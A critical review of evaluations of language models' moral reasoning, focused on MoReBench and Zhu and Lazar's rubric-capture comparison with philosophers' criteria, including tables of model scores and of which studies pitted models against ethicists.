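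The models weren't tested against humans, but 11 experts did write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the benchmark's dilemmas, as a check that the rubrics didn't favor one side. The good answers scored 0.53 on average for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other. If those figures mean 53 and 55 out of 100, all 13 models in Zhu and Lazar's comparison did better, with scores between 63 and 75. But the formula printed in *MoReBench* produces scores from −1 to 1. If the experts' scores are on that scale, they equal about 77 out of 100, slightly more than the best model's score. The dilemmas and the lengths of the answers also differed, so this comparison can't support a claim that either the models or the experts did better.

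Zhu and Lazar argue that the original test was unfair because the expert philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything that matters in a dilemma, while the models wrote analyses, which aren't expected to mention every consideration. When models wrote rubrics instead, the three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The table compares these results with the same models' scores for their ordinary answers.

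| Model | Philosophers' criteria captured by its rubric | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The argument about unequal tasks is good and undermines any inference from low *MoReBench* scores to poor moral knowledge. The results for small models make the high capture rates less impressive, though. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but many criteria may be so general that any sensible list would include them, or the judge may accept loose matches. Scoring each model's rubric against the philosophers' criteria for a different dilemma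 would show how much of the 80-odd percent is generic.

The comparison also needs a second philosopher's rubric. If one philosopher's rubric typically captured 70% of another's, 89% would be remarkable, but if it typically captured 95%, 89% would fall short. The rubrics would also need a similar number of criteria, because a longer list captures more by chance.

Zhu and Lazar also cite the number of points found only in the models' rubrics. Over 11 models and 100 dilemmas, there were 5,748 of these, compared with 2,542 found only in the philosophers' rubrics. They chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, which should have favored the philosophers. But nearly half of the models' unique points concern practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. If we count only the more clearly moral points, which concern consequences,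 duties or rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models' lead almost disappears, at 1,448 to 1,330.

They also argue that the philosophers' criteria were needlessly hard to satisfy. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria did combine several requirements, contrary to the benchmark's own instructions. But a requirement to explain how a consideration affects the conclusion may be exactly what a philosopher values. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, so the test can't reveal expert skill.

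Language models served as judges at almost every stage. In *MoReBench*'s check against expert graders, GPT-oss-120b's lowest F1 score in any category was 76 out of 100. Two experts doing the same task agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, so it isn't trivial for people either. That check covered grading ordinary answers, but Zhu and Lazar used the same judge to decide whether two differently worded rubrics express the same idea, which may be harder.

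GPT-5.4 also helped count the unique points, and its own rubrics had 4.4 unique points for every one in the philosophers' rubrics, the highest ratio. The next highest was 2.9 to 1, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may write more thorough rubrics, or it may recognize points like its own more readily. To distinguish these explanations, philosophers could grade a sample of the matches without knowing who wrote which rubric.

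### Which models have faced ethicists?

The studies with trained ethicists as opponents used much older models than the studies without them.

| Study | Newest models | Human opponents | Who or what set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* | GPT-4 | One ethicist | Laypeople, business students, 17 academics and clergy |
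| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same ethicist | Laypeople |
| Kilov and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 | Nine philosophers | Laypeople |
| Strimling and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 555 members of the public | Their average rating |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Majority of three annotators |
| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Philosophers' rubrics, applied by models |

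The models in the first three rows date from 2023 to early 2025, several generations before current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with irrelevant details is therefore poor evidence that current models have the same weakness, and the near-tie between GPT-4 and Appiah may understate what a current model could do.

Repeating Kilov and colleagues' second experiment with current models would be fairly cheap, since the original needed only 2,688 comparisons. Using philosophers as graders and editing all the answers to a similar style would address the two main objections to the existing results.
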